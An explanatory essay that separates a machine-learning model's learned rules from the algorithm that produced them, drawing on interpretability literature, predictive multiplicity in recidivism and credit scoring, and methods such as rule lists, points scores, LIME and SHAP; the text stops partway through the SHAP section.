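# Understanding a model's rules and understanding its learning algorithm: what explanations are for in high-stakes decisions

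## What separates a model's rules from the algorithm that learned them?

Machine learning lets a computer make predictions without anybody writing down how to make them. People supply past cases with known outcomes, and a program searches the cases for patterns and produces a model, which is a mathematical function that takes the facts of a new case and returns a prediction. Lenders use models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, doctors to estimate a patient's risk of disease, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Programmers determine every prediction in older, rule-based software, but in machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out in *Philosophy of science at sea*, they determine only how the program learns.

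A learning algorithm produces a model's rules from a particular set of data, and a person can understand either the algorithm or the rules without understanding the other. A statistician who teaches the algorithm may not know why a bank's model rejected a particular applicant, while a loan officer may know the model's rules without knowing how they were learned. When a model helps to decide about treatment, credit, liberty or public benefits, people can easily ask for an explanation of one and receive an explanation of the other.

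Most models in such settings come from supervised learning, whose parts Stein and Raidl (2026) lay out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Each past case is a pair (x, y). The x holds the facts on file, and the y is the label, the recorded outcome that the model is supposed to predict. For a lender, x might be an applicant's payment history and housing, and y whether the loan went bad. Together these pairs make up the training data. The designers then choose a family of candidate functions, for instance all weighted sums of the inputs, or all neural networks of a certain shape (a neural network passes its inputs through layers of many small weighted sums). They also choose a loss function L, which puts a number on how far a prediction f(x) falls from the label y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its average over the n training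 cases is the objective, the quantity to make small:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The learning algorithm is the method used to search the family for a function with a low average loss. For neural networks it is usually some form of gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the loss. The function it ends with is the model. The algorithm, the family and the objective together form the learning procedure, which does not include the training data or the model.

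A low average error on the training data doesn't show that a model will work on new cases, since it could have memorised the training cases. Developers therefore hold back a test set, which isn't used in training, and count the model's mistakes on it. They change the settings and train again if the result is poor, and usually put the model to use if it is good. A good test score is evidence that the model will do well on further cases from the same source. But the score only counts right and wrong answers, so two models with quite different rules can get the same score.

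### One algorithm, two towns

An example with invented figures shows how much a model's rules depend on the data. A lender knows whether each past borrower had missed a payment before and whether they rent or own a home. For each of these two facts, the learning algorithm splits the borrowers into two groups, predicts the majority outcome in each group, and counts the errors. It then keeps the fact that gives fewer errors. Each of two towns has ten past borrowers, four of whom defaulted.

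| Town | Question | Borrowers who answer yes | Borrowers who answer no | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missed a payment? | 4, of whom 3 defaulted: predict default, 1 error | 6, of whom 1 defaulted: predict repayment, 1 error | 2 |
| A | Rents? | 5, of whom 2 defaulted: predict repayment, 2 errors | 5, of whom 2 defaulted: predict repayment, 2 errors | 4 |
| B | Missed a payment? | 4, of whom 2 defaulted: a tie, 2 errors either way | 6, of whom 2 defaulted: predict repayment, 2 errors | 4 |
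| B | Rents? | 5, of whom 4 defaulted: predict default, 1 error | 5, of whom none defaulted: predict repayment, 0 errors | 1 |

In Town A, the missed-payment question gives 2 errors and the renting question gives 4, so the algorithm keeps the missed-payment question. The resulting model predicts default if the applicant has missed a payment. In Town B, the renting question gives 1 error and the missed-payment question gives 4, so the model predicts default if the applicant rents. For an applicant who rents and has never missed a payment, Town A's model predicts repayment and Town B's predicts default. For a homeowner who has missed a payment, Town A's model predicts default and Town B's predicts repayment.

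Anyone can run this algorithm with a pencil, and a reader who has followed the description understands it fully. But before seeing the figures, that reader could not have said whether renters in Town B would get loans.

Someone who knows the learning algorithm and has the ten records can work out the rule by counting. This is not possible with a large neural network. Someone with its training program and all of its data can run the training again, but that produces another long list of weights, and they would still have to find out what those weights do.

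Reasoning backwards from the rule also fails. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but yield nearly the same straight line under the same fitting method. A person who has only the line cannot tell which dataset it came from, or whether fitting a straight line was sensible.

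### Three things that people call an algorithm

Some of the confusion between the two kinds of understanding comes from the word "algorithm". Creel (2020) notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. In the toy case, the first counts errors, and the second is "check whether the applicant rents; if yes, predict default", which Town B's finished model runs on each new applicant.

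Lawyers and journalists usually use "algorithm" differently, to mean a scoring formula that an institution applies to people, whatever its origin. In Arkansas, the Department of Human Services replaced nurses' assessments with a computer program for setting the hours of home care that disabled people receive. Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a 2017 decision of the state's supreme court, calls the program a "computer algorithm" and records the recipients' allegation that it cut their hours by 43 percent on average. The next year a judge barred the department from using it, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's headline, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), used both words for it. The judge ruled that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the rules allowing its use. That objection would apply whether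 a machine had learned the formula from data or an official had written it.

European judges use the word "algorithm" in much the same way. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The dispute led to the judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). Paragraph 59 of the judgment gives an algorithm as an example of a complex mathematical formula, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

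From here on, "algorithm" means the learning method, and "model" means the function it produces. A "rule" is a statement of how the model's output depends on its inputs, whether or not the model stores it in that form. Leblanc observes that machine-learning researchers apply "model" loosely to an algorithm, a single function or a whole family of functions, and he reserves it for the family. Stein and Raidl avoid the word and write "prediction function".

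The choice of words matters in practice. If an official ordered Town B's lender to disclose its algorithm, the lender could fully and honestly explain how the program counts errors, and renters would still not know what rules the model applies to them.

### How the literature draws the line

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticized researchers for calling models "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word meant, and it distinguished three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree holds all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training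 algorithm. For linear models, which are weighted sums of their inputs, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for modern neural networks, and no good explanation of why their training works as well as it does.

The town lender's model is transparent at every one of these levels, which is unusual. If the same algorithm kept splitting each group with further questions, using three hundred facts about each of a hundred thousand borrowers, it might return a tree with thousands of branches. The algorithm would be as easy to understand as before, but nobody could hold the tree in mind. Lipton makes a similar point against calling whole families of models interpretable, since a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

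Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method computes an account of a model's behaviour afterwards. For example, the account may list similar past patients for a doctor without showing how the model works.

Molnar's *Scope of Interpretability*, a textbook treatment, draws nearly the same distinction. Algorithm transparency is understanding how the algorithm learns a model and what kinds of relationship it can learn, and it requires no knowledge of the data or of any particular model. For example, convolutional networks (a kind of neural network for images) learn to detect edges in their lowest layers. One can know this about such networks in general without knowing what a particular one has learned to look for in a chest X-ray. Model interpretability starts from the trained model, and Molnar divides it by scope: the whole model at once, its separate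 parts, or its prediction for a single case.

Molnar adds that understanding the whole model also requires knowing the algorithm and the data. That seems too strong if the aim is only to follow the rule, since a clerk can apply Town B's rule perfectly without knowing where it came from. It is more plausible if the aim is to judge how good the rule is.

There is also disagreement about how much a person must take in to understand a whole model. Molnar doubts that anybody can picture even a linear model with five inputs. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, answers that a person can grasp a function without picturing it. In a linear model, a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount, and each input contributes separately to the total. A loan officer who knows this can say what one more late payment does to any applicant's score. Räz concedes that this grasp weakens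 as inputs are added and may fail above some number of them, so understanding comes in degrees. For practical purposes this is the better view, because a person using a model needs to foresee what it will do, and a mental image is one of several aids to that.

Creel, a philosopher of science, instead distinguishes three forms of transparency in complex computation generally, including climate models and telescope software. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data used. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), an outsider might request source code for structural transparency and logs of individual training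 or prediction runs for run transparency.

Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three without the others, and her examples support this. Astronomers on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but they found coding errors that their field had missed only when they compared two standard software packages. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's memory, which neither the mathematics nor the code would reveal. In criminal justice, which is closer to the present subject, scores that predict reoffending often use the number of prior arrests. Where police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same conduct, the scores reflect that difference. One has to know how the data were collected to discover this, because inspecting the algorithm or the code will not reveal it.

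In a footnote, she says that functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the learned one, and she invites others to subdivide it. The distinction matters a good deal for neural networks, because she says people know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned one arrives at its classifications. She describes the same split in genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps the ones that perform best. People write the procedure for mutation and selection, but the resulting program can be long and unintuitive, so they can know its general class without knowing the program itself.

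Creel's terms also exactly describe what happened in the two towns. The lenders used the same algorithm and could have used identical code. The difference was in the run, specifically the ten records used for training. An auditor who demanded the source code of both training programs would in that case receive identical files. Researchers still use her scheme, and *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) restates its practical lesson that the useful form of transparency depends on the task.

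Stein and Raidl call the two gaps in knowledge prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns a finished model has encoded. Learning opacity means not understanding how training produced the model. In their stricter wording, it means not understanding how a neural network's weights evolve during training or the phenomena that appear in the process.

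Learning opacity can remain even when the learning algorithm is fully known. Engineers write the training program and can record every weight at every step, yet training still surprises them. In benign overfitting, for example, a network fits even the random noise in its training data, which should ruin its predictions on new cases but doesn't. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity largely to the complexity of training, and since it persists under full access, more disclosure would not remove it. They expect that a better understanding of training would also help people see what finished models have learned. That may well be true for neural networks, but understanding training is not always necessary for understanding what was learned, as the loan officer with the rules above the desk shows.

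In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif reports the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between lacking insight into how a model operates and lacking insight into what it represents. A bank could print every weight in its neural network and trace every multiplication for an applicant, yet still not know that some combination of those weights tracks whether people rent. The bank would have access to the numbers without yet knowing the rule. It would face prediction opacity on Stein and Raidl's definition, because that definition concerns patterns in the world.

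### One prediction, the whole model, and the reasons for a rule

A local explanation gives the reason for a single prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all the cases it might meet. In Town B the two are nearly the same, because the reason for any one refusal is also the entire model. In a tree with thousands of branches, they differ. A refused applicant's prediction depends on one path from top to bottom, perhaps a dozen questions long, and she can follow it without knowing anything about the rest of the tree.

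Explaining a single prediction is often much easier than explaining the whole model. In Molnar's example, apartment prices may depend on size in a complicated way across the whole market, yet rise in almost a straight line between 90 and 110 square metres. But Creel warns that understanding one part of a program is not the same as understanding the whole. Anyone might be able to trace the path that leads straight to an error message, but that wouldn't make the program transparent. Similarly, an applicant can learn which dozen questions counted against her without learning whether the model judges her neighbours by the same standard. To check that, someone has to look at the whole model, or at least at many of its predictions.

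Stating a rule also doesn't justify it. "Predict default if the applicant rents" describes Town B's model completely and accurately, but it gives no reason to think the rule is a good basis for decisions. The evidence for the rule is that four of five renters defaulted and none of five owners did. Suppose all four defaulters worked at a factory that closed that winter. Then the rule reflects the closure, and a lender using it next year will turn away renters who would have paid. Even if the pattern lasted, somebody would still have to judge whether a lender ought to refuse people credit for renting, which they couldn't do by counting the model's errors.

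The same difficulty arises in real models, though less obviously. Leblanc writes that being able to read a model "yields clarity, not a guarantee". Lipton describes how a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the data also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Someone who read the weight correctly but took it as a reason for or against vaccination would be making a mistake that reading the model could not correct.

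Beisbart and Räz argue that when people affected by a decision claim a right to an explanation, they mostly want the justification, meaning the reasons that support the decision. Giving those reasons requires some account of how the system works, but not a full one. For example, a renter in Town B cannot object that a factory closure distorted the figures until somebody tells her that renting counted against her.

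## What does knowing the learning procedure tell you?

A refused renter needs to know the rule, but the people who build models can often do more with the learning procedure. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the strongest case for studying that procedure. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, and students learn what those lines do in an ordinary university course. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can explain how they separate cats from dogs except by listing the weights and the arithmetic.

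### A short program and a long list of weights

The argument depends on compressibility, which here means whether a short description can replace a long one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, Lillicrap and Kording know of no short way to judge a position. At 800 moves with about 100 options each, Go has 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, plausible games. If each hint ruled out half the remaining games, eighteen hints would leave a single game of tic-tac-toe, while Go would take more than five thousand. Players have long tried to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the long tail of rules for good play, in which the rules after the most important few still matter a great deal, so anyone who follows only a short list plays badly.

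People have looked for a short description of how to play Go well and not found one. That is better evidence that none exists than the number of possible games, which can't establish this by itself. In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The heaps can be any size, so the number of possible games is unlimited, yet a short calculation on the heap sizes gives a winning move whenever one exists.

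There is more direct evidence for image recognition. Researchers tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but could not easily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Nobody could understand the smaller networks either. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to how much the networks must know about the world. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but could not work out one fact from the other using any general principle. A system that recognises thousands of kinds of object needs a great deal of such knowledge.

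They conclude that knowing the procedure is more useful for changing a system. Trained weights are of little use outside the exact task they perform, but someone who knows the architecture, the loss function and the learning algorithm can vary them and train again. If the lender in Town A wants to start lending to businesses, its rule about missed payments won't help much, but it can run the same procedure on the records of business borrowers. If Town B's lender discovers that a factory closure distorted its figures, it can leave out the affected borrowers and retrain, while someone who had only the finished rule could do little except stop using it.

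This is a good argument about engineering. Lillicrap and Kording meant it as advice to neuroscientists, whom they urge to study how brains learn before trying to decode what individual connections do. It helps the renter much less, and Lindsay (2020) identifies the reason in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*. On the view she describes, the architecture, objective and learning algorithm give a compact account of a network because its particular computations emerge from them. But she adds that the dataset is "undeniably non-compact", and the records were the only difference between Towns A and B.

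### What a guarantee covers

Someone who knows the procedure can also prove things about every model it might return, before seeing any of them. The simplest result of this kind concerns a procedure that picks one rule from a finite family of N rules. Each rule has an error rate on the n training cases and a true error rate, which is its error rate over all the cases that the same source could supply. With probability at least 1 − d, the gap between the two is, for every rule in the family, at most

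√( (ln N + ln(2/d)) / 2n )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and d is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading sample. The proof starts with a single rule fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance of a gap larger than g is at most 2e^(−2ng²). With N rules, the chance that at least one has such a gap is at most N times that bound. Setting 2N × e^(−2ng²) equal to d and solving for g gives the formula.

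Suppose a lender records twenty yes-or-no facts about each borrower. Its procedure chooses a list of these facts, and the model predicts default for anyone to whom at least one fact on the list applies. Each fact is either on the list or off it, so N, the number of possible rules, is 2²⁰, or about a million. The lender has 10,000 past borrowers and accepts a 5 percent risk of a misleading sample. Then ln N is 13.86 and ln(2/0.05) is 3.69, which add up to 17.55. Dividing by 20,000, twice the number of borrowers, gives 0.00088, and the square root of that is 0.030, or about 3 percentage points. If the chosen rule is wrong about 12 percent of the past borrowers, the lender can be fairly confident that the rule's true error rate is between 9 and 15 percent.

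Enlarging the family widens the gap only slightly, because the formula uses the logarithm of N, but having few cases widens it a lot. The procedure in the two towns could return six different rules, counting the two that give everybody the same prediction. With ten borrowers and the same 5 percent risk, the formula allows a gap of 52 points. Town B's rule made one error in ten, so its true error rate could be as high as 62 percent.

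The guarantee holds whichever of the million rules the procedure returns. A regulator could rely on it after checking only the size of the family, the number of records and the training error. But the calculation is the same whether the list contains missed payments or renting, so nobody can use it to find out which rule the procedure returned. The proof assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. If a factory closure caused the defaults, next year's borrowers come from a different source, and the guarantee no longer applies.

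For large neural networks, this bound is useless. A network with a million weights, each stored as 32 binary digits, belongs to a family of up to 2 to the power of 32 million functions. With 10,000 cases, the formula allows a gap of about 3,300 percentage points, though no gap can exceed 100. Theorists have proved sharper bounds, but developers mostly rely on the test set. When they test a finished model on 10,000 new cases, the model counts as a family of one, and the formula allows a gap of 1.4 points. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same source. This contract does not depend on knowing the learning procedure.

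### Equally accurate models, different people refused

Several rules in a family may have the same error rate, and then accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. According to *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019), he was warning against reading too much into explanations. If several models fit the data about equally well but suggest different accounts of how the data arose, a researcher shouldn't treat any one account as a finding about the world.

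Marx and colleagues turned to what multiplicity does to the people being scored. They give a small example with 100 cases and two yes-or-no facts, in which the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of the facts holds. No weighted sum of the two facts can get every case right. Four different models tie for the best result:

| First fact | Second fact | Cases | Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
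|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | 25 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Each model is right about 75 cases and wrong about a different 25, so any two disagree about 50. Whoever picks the model therefore decides which quarter of the people will get the wrong prediction, and can't use accuracy to make that choice because it is the same for every model.

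To measure the problem in real data, they took the most accurate model they could find and considered every rival whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one rival would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the institution switched to a single rival. They trained weighted-sum models on records, published by the news organisation ProPublica, of 5,380 people scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating whether defendants will reoffend. Ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy 17 percent. For one person whom the best model predicted would be rearrested, they found a rival that predicted the opposite and had the same error rates, 32.7 percent in training and 33.4 percent in testing.

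Across eight datasets on reoffending and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. When the label was rearrest for a violent crime, model choice affected the predictions for 72.9 percent of African-Americans but 37.2 percent of white people.

Two yes-or-no models can disagree about many people only if at least one of them is often wrong. Whenever they disagree about a person, one of them is wrong, so the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If both models are wrong 1 percent of the time, they disagree about at most 2 percent of people. If both are wrong a third of the time, as with COMPAS, they could in principle disagree about two thirds. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that competing models can also assign substantially different risk scores, and gives mortality prediction as a case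 where the difference would change a patient's treatment.

More recent evidence from Spain is milder. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used records of about 17,500 releases to train scoring models that give whole-number points for up to 43 facts about a prisoner. They collected 78 models with similar accuracy and error rates across demographic groups. The points differed considerably between models. Yet for a person released in 2019, two models picked at random gave the same prediction 91 percent of the time, and nearly 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78. Most disagreements involved people close to the threshold between the two predictions.

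These figures are closer to the American ones than they look. Marx and colleagues searched for any weighted-sum model that would change a given person's prediction, and a pool of 78 models can miss many such models. When Marx and colleagues instead tried 1,100 models from standard software, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent in the same COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo also imposed conditions that Marx and colleagues did not, such as that an adverse fact may never lower a person's score, and they suggest that these may have kept the models closer together. Even so, about 30 percent of the 1,881 people in their test set, or some 560, would have received a different prediction from at least one of the models.

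The Catalan result also matters for explanations. If a prisoner whom all 78 models rate as high risk asked which facts counted most against him, the answer would depend on which model the prison had adopted. Each possible answer would correctly describe one of the models.

Singh and Castillo propose giving every prisoner the lowest score that any of the models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0 to 27.8 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 percent, so the public would bear some of the harm. They cite Dai and colleagues (2025), who found that a model drawn at random from an equally accurate set can be much more discriminatory than the fairest one in it. An institution that accepts whichever model it happens to get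 may be treating some groups worse for no gain in accuracy.

### The same code, the same data and a different random start

Training a neural network twice on the same records can produce different rules, because training starts from random weights. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions.

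In one experiment, the researchers trained networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. This complication is common in hospital patients, and doctors can treat it better if they catch it early. The researchers trained fifteen networks, using three designs and starting each from five random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights. The networks scored similarly on ordinary test data, between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of how well they found true cases without raising false alarms.

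Doctors diagnose the condition from creatinine, a substance in the blood. Hospitals usually measure it in routine morning tests, but patients who need closer watching may have extra tests at other hours. A network could therefore learn to respond to the timing of a test, which reflects staff routines and might be different in another hospital. To check, the researchers shifted the recorded times of day, and then also removed the blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the fifteen scores spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other. The researchers acknowledge that routine and physiology aren't cleanly separate, since kidney function varies over the day and the other blood tests carry some medical information.

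A hospital could not have learned from the training code which of these networks it had, but the experiment also supports Lillicrap and Kording's point about changing systems. Since nothing in the procedure forced the networks to rely on timing, a change to the procedure might stop them from doing so. In a preliminary trial, D'Amour and colleagues trained a network without the time stamps, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. The fix required knowledge of the procedure, but somebody first had to find out what the trained networks relied on.

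### Why training surprises the people who run it

Stein and Raidl compare training to processes that people can describe exactly but still not foresee. One example is a formula biologists use for population size, which multiplies the current value x by 1 − x and then by 4 to get the value for the next generation. After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996. The formula is fully known, but the practical way to find its later values is to run it. Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity in neural networks to the initial weights, feedback during training and the training data.

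Engineers draw the initial weights at random from a range they choose. Stein and Raidl cite 2010 experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing only the settings of this draw made a difference of up to 12 percentage points in test error for one common type of network unit. Badly chosen weights can push units into a region where their output hardly responds to changes in their input. The weights feeding those units then receive only tiny corrections, and training may be very slow or fail. There are few principled guidelines for avoiding this, so engineers often rely on trial and error.

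Feedback arises from the way gradient descent corrects the weights. At each step, the algorithm changes a weight by

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

where the slope measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The slope for one weight depends on the current values of the others. Take an invented model with only two weights, a and b, which predicts a × b × x, and a single training case with x = 1 and y = 1. With the squared loss (1 − ab)², the slope for a is −2b(1 − ab), and the slope for b is −2a(1 − ab). Start from a = 2 and b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first step a stays where it is, because b is zero, while b rises to 0.4. In the second step a moves to 2.016, because b has changed. Had both weights started at zero, neither would ever have moved.

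With two weights, anyone can follow this on paper. With millions, each correction changes the conditions for all later ones, and Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers lack a workable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers rely on experiments instead, but Stein and Raidl report a critique by Herrmann and colleagues (2024), who found that machine learning experiments are often biased towards the result their designers hope for, and that some findings could not be reproduced.

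Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that the eye could not detect it, and the retrained model changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images. They designed the alteration to do damage, so ordinary noise in a dataset need not have such a large effect. But someone who inspected the training images beforehand would have had no warning. The order of the data also matters. Networks that learned to classify simple shapes before more varied ones reached a different accuracy from networks that did not.

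Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity "may be irreducible", because the same properties make learning possible. A network that didn't respond to its training data could not learn from them. This is a convincing argument that forecasting has limits, but it doesn't rule out studying the model after training. In another of their examples, a ball sits on the ridge of a roof, and a tiny nudge decides which side it rolls down. Nobody can predict where it will land, but anyone can look afterwards. They also allow for coarser descriptions of training, much as ecologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey without following each animal. They think that finding the right level of detail for neural networks is a promising line of work.

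### Does progress in reading networks weaken the argument?

Lillicrap and Kording's case depends on the premise that nobody can describe the trained weights compactly, and they concede that somebody may yet find a way. Lindsay was more hopeful in 2020. She pointed to a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 percent of a network's weights from the remaining 5 percent, and to a method for training networks that work equally well with a fraction of the usual weights. Both findings suggest that trained networks contain much redundancy. But a shorter description isn't necessarily readable. Five percent of a million weights is still 50,000 numbers, and the shrunken ImageNet networks had already shown that a small network can be as hard to understand as a large one.

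Since then, researchers have learned to identify some of the patterns that large networks respond to and to trace some of them through to an output. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. By Lillicrap and Kording's demanding standard, a useful description would let engineers write a powerful network directly, without training one, and these partial descriptions fall far short of that.

People affected by a decision seldom need a complete description of the network. A doctor may want to know whether a kidney model depends on the time of day, and D'Amour and colleagues answered that question by changing the inputs and watching the predictions, without describing the weights. So people can learn the particular rules that concern them even if no compact description of the whole network exists.

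The premise also fits some models used in high-stakes decisions less well than it fits Go or image recognition. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo compared their scoring models with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. They averaged each method's accuracy on people who reoffended with its accuracy on people who did not, and got 70.0 percent for the scoring models and 70.7 percent for CatBoost. Although reoffending is not simple, a longer model apparently gets little more out of the 43 recorded facts than a short list of points that a prison officer could read directly.

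## How can a trained model's rules be read, and how far can the reading be trusted?

Singh and Castillo made the Catalan scores readable by restricting their form before training. CatBoost has no such restriction, so finding its rules requires a separate method applied to the trained model. Restricting the form may reduce accuracy, while studying an opaque model after training leaves its accuracy unchanged but may give an incomplete or wrong account of its rules.

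### Models that people can read directly

The simplest readable model is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that a person checks in order until one applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives one that a program called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A 19-year-old man with a clean record and his lawyer can both see that the model predicts his arrest from his age and sex alone, and that it does not use the seriousness of the current charge.

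Short lists are hard to find. According to Rudin, programs that add one condition at a time may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS instead looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01 and there are 10,000 training cases, an extra rule has to remove at least 100 errors to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems that eliminate large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

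A points-based score adds up whole numbers and converts the total into a risk:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_d x_d

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each x is a fact about the person and each b is the number of points that fact is worth. A total of −1 means a risk of 27 percent, 0 means 50 percent and 1 means 73 percent. RiskSLIM, a program from Rudin's research group, restricts each b to whole numbers between −10 and 10 and adds a penalty of λ for every b that isn't zero, so most facts drop out. One of its models for predicting arrest has just five terms, each worth 1 or −1. Doctors have drawn up hundreds of such scores by hand, but the work is slow. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables, and RiskSLIM helped him do it.

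A few whole-number points are too coarse for a fact like blood pressure if both high and low values are dangerous. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, and it can also include terms for pairs of facts:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here p is the predicted probability, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. The term b is a starting value, each f with one subscript is a curve for a single fact, and each f with two subscripts is a surface for a pair of facts. With 40 facts there are 780 possible pairs, so developers usually keep only the few that improve the predictions most.

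A clinician reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and looking up the height above it. If the age curve has a height of −0.4 at 50 and 0.6 at 75, a 75-year-old's log-odds are 1.0 higher than those of an otherwise identical 50-year-old, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The older patient's risk is then 23 percent if the younger one's is 10 percent, and 64 percent if the younger one's is 40 percent. When age also appears in a pairwise term, the clinician has to add the difference on that term's surface, which software usually draws as a coloured grid. A curve that falls where it should rise on medical grounds is a reason to check the data, as doctors learned from a pneumonia model.

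The curves make up the whole model, so someone who reads them correctly knows exactly what it computes. But a curve, like the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu model, can't be relied on to guide treatment.

### Explaining a single prediction afterwards

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model whose predictions depend only on two yes-or-no factors, A and B. The model predicts a risk of 10 percent for a patient with neither factor, 20 percent with A alone, 15 percent with B alone and 45 percent with both. A list of these four predictions describes the model completely. With 40 such factors there would be about a trillion combinations, too many to read, so explanation methods summarize the model's behaviour around one patient in a few numbers.

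LIME, one of the best-known methods, builds a small readable model that imitates the opaque one near a single case. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes the steps. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the opaque model on each of them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, and the copies most like the original count most. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation. In symbols, if f is the opaque model and g the weighted sum, LIME looks for a simple g that makes the total of

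closeness of copy × (f(copy) − g(copy))²

as small as possible. Take the patient who has both factors, and suppose the fit counts the copies with one factor removed but ignores the copy with neither. The best weighted sum is then −10 + 30A + 25B, where A and B are 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. It matches the model's predictions of 45, 20 and 15 percent exactly. For a patient with neither factor, though, it gives a risk of −10 percent, which is impossible.

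### Shapley values, and three models that share them

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the most widely used version in machine learning, divides a prediction among the facts in the record. It adds the facts one at a time, notes how much each one changes the prediction, and averages over all the orders in which they could be added. For fact j out of d facts, the formula is

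φ_j = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of facts in S and v(S) is the model's output when only those facts are known. For the others, SHAP usually averages the output over values drawn from the data. In the hospital example it is simpler to treat an unknown factor as absent.

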